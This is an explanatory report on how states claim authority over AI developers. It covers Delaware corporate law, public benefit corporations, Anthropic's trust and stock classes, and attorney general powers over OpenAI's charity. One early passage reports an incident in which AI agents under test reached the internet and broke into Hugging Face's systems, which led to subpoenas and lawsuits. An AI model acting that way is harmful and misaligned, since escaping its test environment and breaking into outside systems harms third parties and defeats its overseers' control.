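# Jurisdictional overlap and forum shopping in state oversight of AI developers

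## Which states can claim power over an AI developer?

In the United States, companies are formed under state law, which also covers most of the harms they can do to the public, such as consumer fraud, product injuries and misuse of charitable money. A company that builds AI models therefore answers to several states at once. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is chartered in Delaware, for example, but its executives work in San Francisco and people use its products in every state. Officials have taken action on the basis of all three ties.

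Delaware was the first state to act. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit parent into a for-profit company. A year later she announced that she would not object to a revised plan, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that her office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence.

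The hack in that title happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California, OpenAI's home, had worked with Delaware on the earlier review. It sued over the hack on 16 November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

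States where OpenAI is neither chartered nor headquartered have been just as active. Florida sued the company on 1 June 2026 over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. Within two weeks, 42 attorneys general, at least 40 of them from such states, had opened a joint investigation, and New York's had subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the treatment of minors, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took the concerns "seriously" and meant to "engage constructively". After the Hugging Face hack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, as Gold (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. A coalition of 15 states, including Pennsylvania, also demanded answers from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding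 Transparency From OpenAI*).

### Charter, headquarters and users

The *state of incorporation* is the state that issued a company's charter, the document that creates the company and fixes its basic structure. The company may have no office there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, this state's law governs dealings among the company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, wherever those people live. The *headquarters state* is where the leadership runs the company, and most of the staff and records are usually there too. A *user state* is tied to the developer only because people there use its products or suffer harm from them.

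One state can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is headquartered in California, which, as the most populous state, probably also has the most ChatGPT users. Delaware has users too, so its attorney general could bring an ordinary consumer case on their behalf without relying on OpenAI's charter.

Some states do not fit neatly into this scheme. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, has its headquarters in Starbase, Texas, but the prospectus for its stock-market listing, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), gives an address in Hawthorne, California, for its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen. A state where a company has a factory, a branch office or a data center has a stronger claim to power over it than a state where it only has users. The size of that advantage depends on whether the conduct in dispute took place in the state.

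### Making rules, hearing cases, enforcing orders

People who say a state "has jurisdiction" over an AI company may mean any of three powers, and a state can hold one without the others.

Rule-making power is the power to set a standard that the company must meet. Sometimes the standard is a new statute written for AI. A California law, for example, requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. In December 2025, xAI asked a federal court to block the law as unconstitutional, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Often, though, the standard comes from an older law. Florida relies mainly on its general statute against deceptive and unfair trade practices, which can apply to chatbots without mentioning them specifically.

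A state's courts also need personal jurisdiction, the power to make a company answer a lawsuit there, which depends on the company's ties to the state. A state where a developer has users but not its headquarters has to argue for those ties in detail, as the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) does. It alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida and earns OpenAI millions of dollars a year there, and it gives a separate reason for each defendant. For example, it argues that Florida courts have jurisdiction over the nonprofit parent because it sets the policies that govern ChatGPT, and over a subsidiary that holds the core intellectual property because that subsidiary profits from the product. OpenAI can contest each of these points. California does not need to make such arguments because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

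A court with the power to hear a case may still have to apply another state's law. A California judge hearing a shareholder's suit against the directors of a Delaware company, for example, would normally apply Delaware law to the directors' duties.

Enforcement is the power to compel compliance with an order. A Florida court can fine a company for contempt and seize property inside Florida. To reach money held in California, Florida would normally have to take its judgment to a court there. The Constitution requires that court to honor another state's final judgment if the first court had power over the defendant. There is an old exception for penal judgments, and it is debatable whether it covers civil penalties, the fines that a state collects for itself. These limits matter less for a developer that earns revenue in all fifty states than for a foreign company with no American assets, because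 the developer cannot easily ignore a court in a market it wants to keep.

A state can also subpoena a developer and not get what it asked for. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, even the state where OpenAI has its headquarters did not get what it wanted by subpoena. An attorney general in that position has to ask a judge to compel an answer.

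### Charities, businesses and the official who watches both

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states, who sues in the state's name. The duties that matter for AI developers are enforcing consumer law, which covers any company that sells to the state's residents, and supervising charities.

A nonprofit may charge for its work, pay good salaries and run a surplus, but it has no owners, and the people who control it may not pay the surplus out to themselves. A charity's assets are everything it holds for its stated purpose, which can include patents, shares or control of another company as well as cash and buildings. If the directors of an ordinary business sell its best asset too cheaply, the shareholders can sue. A charity has no shareholders, so the job of supervising its directors falls to the attorney general, whose power to keep charitable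 assets on their stated purpose is called charitable trust authority.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice took the mission literally and identified the beneficiaries Attorney General Jennings represented as "all of humanity".

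A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a business, not a charity. Shareholders own it and can profit from it, but its directors must balance shareholders' returns with a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a PBC. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the document with which it registered to sell shares to the public, names the responsible development of advanced AI as its public purpose and lists the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct as a third factor for directors to balance. Because Anthropic did not start out as a charity, charitable trust authority does not give an attorney general power over its assets.

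Since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a for-profit called OpenAI Group PBC. The PBC has several limited liability companies under it, one of which manages ChatGPT subscriptions. Florida sued the Foundation, the PBC, three of these companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its complaint describes all five organizations as Delaware entities with their principal place of business in San Francisco.

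The table compares OpenAI with its main American competitors. Its entries come from that complaint, Anthropic's registration of 26 October 2026, and three quarterly reports: SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the period to 30 September, Alphabet's *Quarterly Report* (2026), to 30 June, and Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), to 31 March. Microsoft's details are long-standing.

| Developer | State of incorporation | Headquarters | Legal form |
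| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | Delaware | San Francisco, California | Nonprofit corporation |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware | San Francisco, California | PBC, under the Foundation's control |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco, California | PBC |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Texas | Starbase, Texas | Ordinary business corporation |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Ordinary business corporation |
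| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Ordinary business corporation |
| Microsoft | Washington | Redmond, Washington | Ordinary business corporation |

Four of the six developers are chartered in Delaware and headquartered in California. SpaceX and Microsoft each have their charter and headquarters in a single state, so only one state has a special claim on each company instead of two. This doesn't affect claims by the states where their users live.

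### Forum shopping

Forum shopping means choosing the state, law or court one expects to be most favorable. Lawyers tend to use the phrase critically, but the choices described here are lawful, and companies, private plaintiffs and states all make them.

Choosing where to incorporate is a form of forum shopping, and a company can change its state of incorporation without moving its offices. Google incorporated in California in 1998 and reincorporated in Delaware in 2003, according to Alphabet's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, but its headquarters are still in Mountain View. Companies usually defend incorporating in Delaware by pointing to its specialist business court and extensive precedent, which make the outcomes of disputes easier to predict.

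Renta (2026), in *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, accuses Delaware, Texas and Nevada of a "race to the bottom", in which each rewrites its corporate law to please insiders and collect fees from new charters. Among other evidence, she cites a Texas law that lets a corporation require a three percent stake before a shareholder can sue. At a company of SpaceX's size, that would be tens of billions of dollars in shares. The charge is serious, but it concerns shareholders. A developer that incorporated in Texas for that rule would gain no defense against a parent in Florida who says a chatbot harmed her child.

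Moving the headquarters is a bigger step because executives, and usually staff, have to move too. It weakens the old state's claim over the company's later conduct, but that state can still protect users who live there.

Private plaintiffs can forum-shop when they choose where to sue. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman on behalf of teenagers and adults whom, they say, its chatbot had harmed. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) places all seven in the company's home state. Suing there is attractive because a defendant sued at home cannot argue that the court lacks power over it. Companies also forum-shop when they sue. xAI challenged California's disclosure law in federal court before the law took effect, so it did not have to wait for the state to choose when and where to litigate.

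A state that sues in its own courts under its own law is forum shopping only if it had a real alternative, since bringing such suits is an attorney general's job. Florida had alternatives. It filed in Highlands County, a mostly rural county in the middle of the state, on the ground that its claims arose there, but it could have said the same of almost any county with ChatGPT users. It also expressly disclaimed every federal claim. That makes the case harder to move, since defendants can generally move a state-court case to federal court if it raises a claim under federal law. The other common route to federal court, a dispute between citizens of different states, is generally closed when the plaintiff is a state, because a state is not a citizen of any state.

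### Which state governs what

How much any of these choices achieves depends on the subject of the dispute, as Florida's suit against OpenAI shows. The complaint recounts and criticizes OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to its present structure. But The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists its ten counts as four of deceptive or unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. None asks the court to police the board or the charity's assets. Bonta, who does have a claim to supervise the charity, brought his November suit under California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, which also apply to businesses that were never charities.

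The grid gives the usual position for each subject.

| Subject | State of incorporation | Headquarters state | User state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board duties | Governs | Little say | Little say |
| Charitable assets | Governs, if it chartered the charity | Shares the power, if the charity operates or holds assets there | Little say, unless the charity holds assets or raises money there |
| Consumer deception | Protects its own residents only | Governs, for its residents and often for conduct inside the state | Governs, for its own residents |
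| Product safety | Protects its own residents only | Governs, for its residents and often for conduct inside the state | Governs, for harm inside the state |

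## What does Delaware control as the state of incorporation?

Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, although executives run all four companies from California. Under the internal affairs doctrine, a court hearing a dispute internal to a company applies the law of the state that issued the company's charter. If an Anthropic stockholder in Ohio sued the directors for approving a merger to enrich themselves, the court would apply Delaware law wherever she filed, because self-dealing by directors is an internal matter. California has codified the rule in section 2116 of its Corporations Code, under which directors of an out-of-state corporation that does business in California are liable there for breaches of duty under the law of the place of incorporation.

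Such a suit would usually end up in Delaware anyway. A Delaware corporation's charter or bylaws may require stockholders to bring internal claims in Delaware's courts, and anyone who joins its board thereby consents to those courts' jurisdiction. A director who lives in San Francisco and has never visited Delaware may have to defend herself there.

### How Delaware came to lead

The doctrine dates from the 1860s, according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*. It was close to common sense then, because most corporations operated in one state and lawyers thought of a corporation as an arm of the legislature that had created it. Then railroads spread companies across many states, and states began to compete for charters. New Jersey sold charters to any company willing to pay. A state that opted out of this market would have lost business to its neighbors,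 so the doctrine survived even though the economy had changed greatly.

New Jersey lost its lead in incorporations in 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed restrictive corporate laws weeks before becoming president. Delaware, which had copied much of New Jersey's permissive statute in 1899, took its place. Delaware built up its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, which decides cases quickly. It also lets a council of corporate lawyers effectively settle each amendment to its corporation statute.

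About two million entities have a Delaware charter, including 67 percent of the Fortune 500, yet only one Fortune 500 company has its headquarters there. By 2022 the charter business supplied more than 28 percent of the state's net revenue. Delaware's legislators therefore have a strong reason to keep companies incorporated there satisfied, and critics hold this against the state in the debate over a race to the bottom.

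### What the Supreme Court has said

The Supreme Court has discussed the internal affairs doctrine in substance only twice, both times in cases about hostile takeovers. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), an Illinois law imposed conditions on tender offers, which are public offers to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders. The law covered companies chartered elsewhere if Illinois residents held 10 percent of the stock. Illinois defended it as a regulation of internal affairs, but the Court rejected the defense. It defined internal affairs as matters "peculiar to the relationships" between a corporation and its current officers, directors and shareholders, which did not include a sale of shares to an outside buyer. Illinois also had no authority over the internal affairs of many of the companies covered, because they were chartered in other states.

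In *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law that covered only companies chartered in Indiana with a substantial number of shareholders there. The Court approved of a system in which a corporation is, "except in the rarest situations", subject to the law of one state, and it recognized a state's interest in stable relations among the people involved in the corporations it charters.

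Neither opinion made the doctrine a constitutional requirement. Delaware's supreme court has said that the Constitution protects it, but the US Supreme Court has never agreed. Delaware's position therefore depends largely on other states' courts continuing to follow the doctrine. So far they all do, though they differ somewhat in how broadly they apply it.

### What this means for an AI developer's board

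Delaware has no regulator that monitors how companies incorporated there are run. Its Division of Corporations processes filings and collects taxes. The legislature writes the rules, and the Court of Chancery applies them when somebody, nearly always a stockholder, sues.

Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves (the duty of loyalty). Judges rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who had no personal stake in it. A decision to release a powerful model early would normally get that deference, even if it turned out badly.

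Directors who make no effort to oversee the company's main risks are more likely to be held liable. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The stockholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, which was critical to the business. An AI developer's directors could face the same claim if they had set up no way to learn of dangerous behavior by its models. Such claims are hard to win because the stockholder must show bad faith, not just a weak system. Any damages go to the company, not to the people who were hurt.

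Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) lets stockholders look for evidence before suing. They can inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, however few shares they own. Since amendments in 2025, they can generally expect to get formal records, such as board minutes and the materials directors received, but e-mails are harder to get. This is still a significant right when a developer keeps its safety discussions private, and members of the public who own no shares have no comparable right.

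### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

A PBC's directors have an additional duty. Sections 362 to 367 of the DGCL set it out:

| Section | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| 362 | The charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and the board must balance it against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects |
| 363 | Formerly required a two-thirds vote to give up PBC status; since 2020 an ordinary majority is enough, unless the charter demands more |
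| 364 | Stock certificates must identify the company as a PBC |
| 365 | Directors owe the balancing duty, but not to the people who are supposed to benefit |
| 366 | The company must report on its public benefit to stockholders at least every two years |
| 367 | Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance |

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives directors more freedom than it takes away. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Elon Musk offered so much more for Twitter than it was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they distrusted him with the platform. A PBC's board could have weighed that distrust. Under section 365, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a result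 that some person of sound judgment could approve, so almost any considered choice between safety and revenue would pass.

Section 367 limits who can sue to enforce the other requirements. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the threshold. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives an offer price of $83 a share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Before the listing, plaintiffs would have needed 2 percent of the company, worth about $28 billion at that price.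 Afterward they needed only $2 million worth, or about 24,100 shares.

So a midsized pension fund or one wealthy individual can now bring a claim that only the largest investors could bring before. Such a plaintiff might sue to defend the company's mission, but an investor who thinks the board has sacrificed too much profit to safety can also sue under Section 367, and most people who hold $2 million of a stock bought it for the return. Delaware's judges have decided very little about the balancing duty, so either kind of plaintiff would have little precedent to rely on.

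### Anthropic's charter and trust

Anthropic's founders supplemented the PBC form with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company and the power to choose directors, because they wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety and still let investors profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the designers of the company's governance and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, also reports the founders' view that outside law did not yet constrain AI companies as it constrains makers of other powerful technologies.

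The registration statement that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 divides the company's stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the trust's directors | No |
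| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The filing warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share lapses only after fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

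On paper, the trust elects a majority of the board. According to Ortutay, the trust fills three of the seven seats, and the other stockholders, in practice the founders, fill three more. The trust nominates the seventh director, who can break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Under the charter in force before the listing, the trust had four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

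The trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors. They do not manage the company or set its strategy, and Gadinis points out that in a serious disagreement they "may not be able to remove a majority". The trust's 2023 design already let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change it without the trustees' agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule it. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as their special share lasts, and the trust to become the dominant power only after enough founders leave.

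Anthropic argues that trustees who gain nothing from the share price can judge the balance between mission and profit more fairly than investors can. That is reasonable, but there is little experience to test it against. In a paper covered by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School count only three companies, including Anthropic, that ever gave mission guardians power to override investors in a for-profit structure. Of the other two, one ended in failure and one has been through a crisis.

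The purpose stated in the charter can also change. In 2021 it was to develop AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who used charter documents that another researcher had obtained from Delaware. Later versions refer instead to the long-term benefit of humanity. By default, Delaware law requires the board to propose a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the votes to approve it. The founders could supply that majority by themselves, unless the charter gives another class a separate vote.

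### Could a public official enforce the mission?

No official clearly has the power to make Anthropic pursue its purpose. State authority over charitable trusts does not cover the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a noncharitable purpose trust, which exists to carry out a stated aim without having to qualify as a charity.

According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can all enforce Anthropic's trust agreement. Outside investors can sue to enforce it only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. At Anthropic's valuation, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, so apart from a few very large investors, the people with standing to enforce the trust are mostly insiders.

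Under section 367, an attorney general who holds no stock cannot sue over the directors' balancing duty. Delaware's attorney general does, however, have an older power under section 284 to ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. But revocation threatens the company's existence, and a judge would be very unlikely to order it just because directors had weighed safety against revenue badly. Attorneys general and securities regulators could also sue if Anthropic lied about its mission. Such a suit would punish the false statement, and the company could comply afterward by promising less.

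State pension funds routinely buy shares in large listed companies, and section 367 does not exclude public investors. Without any special power, a state treasurer or pension board with $2 million of Anthropic stock could sue over the balance as a stockholder, in Delaware and under Delaware law. The official would face the same director-friendly standard as any other stockholder, and would probably also have to justify to retirees a suit against a company their fund partly owns.

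Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, argues that the states are the wrong overseers. He says that corporate law took shape when most companies were small, local and chartered for a narrow purpose, and that attorneys general no longer have the resources or political will to hold large companies to account. He proposes a federal charter for the leading AI developers, with a single authority, such as Congress, approving their structure. This would give a company like Anthropic the public enforcer it lacks, but enforcement would depend on one authority, which might care less about the mission than the states do. OpenAI differs from Anthropic because a charity controls its PBC, and two attorneys general supervise that charity.

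### What the doctrine leaves out

The internal affairs doctrine now covers only corporate governance in a narrow sense. Courts once read "internal affairs" more broadly, but the term shrank as employees and creditors won legal protections of their own. Consumer, safety and employment law therefore apply to a company in the same way wherever it is chartered.

Whether Delaware law governs an executive's firing can depend on the alleged reason for it. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the chief executive of a Delaware company based in California alleged that the board had forced him out for raising concerns about possible illegal conduct. The company argued that Delaware law applied, since hiring and firing a chief executive looks like an internal matter. The California appeals court disagreed, because retaliation against someone who reports wrongdoing "goes beyond internal governance". An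 AI lab's executive who lost her job after warning about a dangerous model would have a good argument for California law for the same reason.

Under Delaware law, directors also breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly let the company break any law, including another state's, even when doing so is profitable. If California requires a developer to follow a safety procedure and the board decides to ignore it, a stockholder can sue those directors in Delaware.

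### California and New York test the edges

California has tried to regulate the internal governance of companies chartered elsewhere. Section 2115 of its Corporations Code applies parts of California corporate law to an out-of-state corporation if more than half of its business is in California and Californians hold more than half of its voting stock. These rules include cumulative voting, which helps minority shareholders win board seats, and separate votes by each class of stock on a merger. In 1982 a California appeals court enforced the cumulative voting rule against a company chartered in Utah.

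In *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that only Delaware law applied to the shareholder vote on a merger of Examen, a Delaware corporation in California. VantagePoint, an investment fund, held 83 percent of Examen's preferred stock. Under Delaware law the preferred and common shares voted together, and VantagePoint would be outvoted. Under section 2115 of the California Corporations Code the preferred shares would vote separately, and VantagePoint could block the deal. Examen sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and VantagePoint sued in California a few days later. The California judge put VantagePoint's case on hold while the Delaware case went ahead.

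The decision did not repeal section 2115, and Delaware courts cannot bind California courts on the meaning of a California statute. But it showed that a company that sues first in Delaware can usually have the question decided there. Section 2115 also exempts companies listed on the main national exchanges, including Anthropic, so it matters less to the largest AI developers. It could still reach a private AI company whose business and owners are mostly Californian.

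New York's highest court took a different approach in *Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors* (2024). The founders and other common shareholders of FanDuel, a betting company incorporated in Scotland and headquartered in New York, accused its directors of undervaluing their stake in a merger. Scots law was worse for them because directors there owed duties to the company but not to its shareholders. The court held that the law of the place of incorporation presumptively applies, but that a party can overcome the presumption by showing that the place of incorporation has a minimal interest and New York a dominant one. The founders failed to show this because FanDuel had offices and shareholders in Scotland, and only 10 to 15 percent of its revenue came from New York customers.

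An AI developer with a Delaware charter and nearly everything else in San Francisco would have a weaker link to Delaware than FanDuel had to Scotland. If California's courts adopted the *Eccles* test, a litigant could argue that Delaware's interest in that company is minimal, which a strict version of the doctrine would not allow. Delaware would reply that its interest in governing its own corporations is never minimal, wherever they operate, and most courts would probably accept that.

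### Would a weaker commerce clause expose Delaware?

*Dormancy and Delaware* predicts a more serious threat to Delaware's control from the US Supreme Court. The dormant commerce clause is the constitutional limit on state laws that discriminate against trade between states or unduly burden it. The Court used it to strike down the Illinois law in *MITE*, which did not discriminate against outsiders but burdened interstate takeovers more than it benefited Illinois. The note argues that discrimination has become the test that matters since the Court upheld a California rule on imported pork in 2023, so an evenhanded law like the one in *MITE* might now survive. States could then regulate the boards of any company headquartered there.

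The note's example is a law setting qualifications for directors of companies based in California. A more likely example is a law requiring AI startups to have a safety committee on the board, which Fan and Nguyen propose as a corporate law reform in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. If Delaware did not adopt the idea, California could try to impose it on companies based in California. A 2018 California law that set diversity requirements for the boards of public companies headquartered in the state is a partial precedent. Courts struck it down on equal protection grounds and never decided whether it intruded on internal affairs.

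The best reply is that the internal affairs doctrine never depended mainly on the commerce clause. State courts apply it as their own rule for choosing between laws, because a company could not function if its directors had two conflicting sets of duties. *Eccles*, decided a year after the pork case, still applied the law of the place of incorporation. Six of the nine justices in the pork case also thought that courts could continue to weigh the burdens of a neutral state law, so the revival of the *MITE* statute is less certain than the note suggests. A state that imposes its own board rules on other states' companies also invites those states to do the same to its companies.

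The note's worry about home-state courts is harder to dismiss. A Texas court might well refuse to strike down a Texas statute for Delaware's benefit, and its ruling would stand in Texas until the Supreme Court took up the question. For AI safety, though, a state has little reason to invite this conflict with Delaware. California can require a developer to test its models, publish its safety procedures and protect employees who report problems, without regulating who sits on its board. Such rules bind the company wherever it is incorporated, and incorporation gives Delaware no claim to write them.

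## What can an attorney general do to a developer that began as a charity?

A charity has no shareholders, and it often serves a changing group of people who can't all be identified, such as a city's future hospital patients. The attorney general therefore sues on their behalf, a rule that American states took from English law. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case because its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

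California courts treat a charity's assets as if a donor had given them on condition that the charity use them for the purpose in its founding documents. Directors can change how they pursue that purpose, but they can't replace it with another, however worthy. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the board of a Los Angeles hospital had leased the building to a private operator and planned to spend the rent on neighborhood clinics. An appeals court ruled that the money had to go to running a hospital. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, cited the case against OpenAI's first restructuring plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business and paid for projects in health care, education and science instead.

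### Two states, two sources of power

Delaware has power over OpenAI's nonprofit because the nonprofit is incorporated there. The leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, in which the Delaware Supreme Court made the attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries. It also held that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. A transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approved it.

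*Oberly* helps directors too. The court judged them by corporate law rather than the stricter rules for trustees, because the founders had chosen to set up a corporation. In Delaware, a conflict of interest that would undo a trustee's deal does not automatically undo a charity director's.

California's power comes mainly from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Government Code section 12580 onward). Section 12582.1 extends the act to out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. OpenAI's nonprofit clearly fits that definition, since it has its headquarters in California, registered to do business there in January 2016, and joined the attorney general's charity registry in 2017. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations set out the argument for using the act against OpenAI in its *Petition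 for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Attorney General Bonta that April.

Section 12598 gives California's attorney general primary responsibility for protecting the assets of charitable trusts and "public benefit corporations". In California nonprofit law, the latter are a kind of charity, not for-profit PBCs such as Anthropic. Section 12591 preserves the attorney general's older common law powers.

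### Five remedies

The table lists the main remedies from mildest to most drastic. The past cases come from several states because courts in Delaware and California have rarely had to rule on these powers.

| Remedy | Basis in California | Basis in Delaware | Past case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand records and testimony | Government Code 12588 | General subpoena power (title 29, section 2504) | California's 2024 demand to OpenAI |
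| Block a transfer | Suit to enforce the charitable trust; for hospitals, a veto under Corporations Code 5914 | Suit in the Court of Chancery under *Oberly* | Milton Hershey School Trust, Pennsylvania, 2002 |
| Remove directors | Corporations Code 5223, written for charities chartered in California | The Court of Chancery's general powers over directors | Bishop Estate, Hawaii, 1999 |
| Redirect assets | Charitable trust law | Charitable trust law | Blue Cross of California, 1996 |
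| End the corporation | Corporations Code 6510 and 6511 | DGCL 284 | National Rifle Association, New York, refused in 2022 |

Under section 12588, California's attorney general can order anyone connected with a charity to testify under oath and hand over its books. On 6 December 2024, a deputy attorney general, Christopher Lamerdin, asked OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025). He cited a clause in the nonprofit's founding documents that irrevocably dedicates its assets to its charitable purpose. An attorney general doesn't need proof of wrongdoing to ask such questions, and the answers can show whether a lawsuit is worth bringing.

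An attorney general can sue to block a charity from giving up control of a company. The closest precedent for OpenAI is from 2002, when the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for poor children, wanted to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey company. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued and won an injunction, and the trust dropped the sale. The appeals court thought that even a price above market value might not make up for losing control of such a company. *Not for Private Gain* makes the same point about OpenAI, that control of a leading AI developer might matter more to the nonprofit's purpose than any sum it could get in exchange.

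The Hershey case also shows how the power can go wrong. The attorney general, who was running for governor, worried openly about what a sale would do to the town of Hershey. The company's shares rose by about a quarter on news of the sale and lost most of that gain when it fell through. The children who were the trust's beneficiaries may well have been better off with the sale.

Under section 5914 of California's Corporations Code, a nonprofit needs the attorney general's written consent to sell a hospital. In 2015 Kamala Harris, who then held the office, approved the sale of six Catholic hospitals to a for-profit chain, but on conditions so demanding that the buyer withdrew. A sale of AI models or shares in an AI company needs no such consent, so the attorney general would have to sue to stop it. In practice, the threat of a suit gave Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Jennings, much the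 same leverage, because investors had made some of their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure soon, and a year of litigation might have cost the company more than a compromise.

**Removing directors.** In 1998, Hawaii's attorney general asked a court to remove the trustees of the Bishop Estate, a multibillion-dollar trust that funds schools for Native Hawaiian children, over allegations of mismanagement and self-dealing. In May 1999, a judge suspended four of the five trustees and accepted the resignation of the fifth. The Internal Revenue Service's threat to take away the estate's tax exemption helped the case. Courts normally have to find serious misconduct, not just bad judgment, before they remove a director. California would face a further obstacle with OpenAI, because section 5223 covers charities chartered in California, and the membership of a Delaware board looks like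 an internal affair.

**Redirecting assets.** In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. In 1996, after a long fight with regulators and consumer groups, Blue Cross gave more than $3 billion to two new foundations, including the California Endowment. The petitioners asked Bonta for a similar transfer of OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. Blue Cross is an imperfect precedent for action by an attorney general, because the state's Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, led those negotiations.

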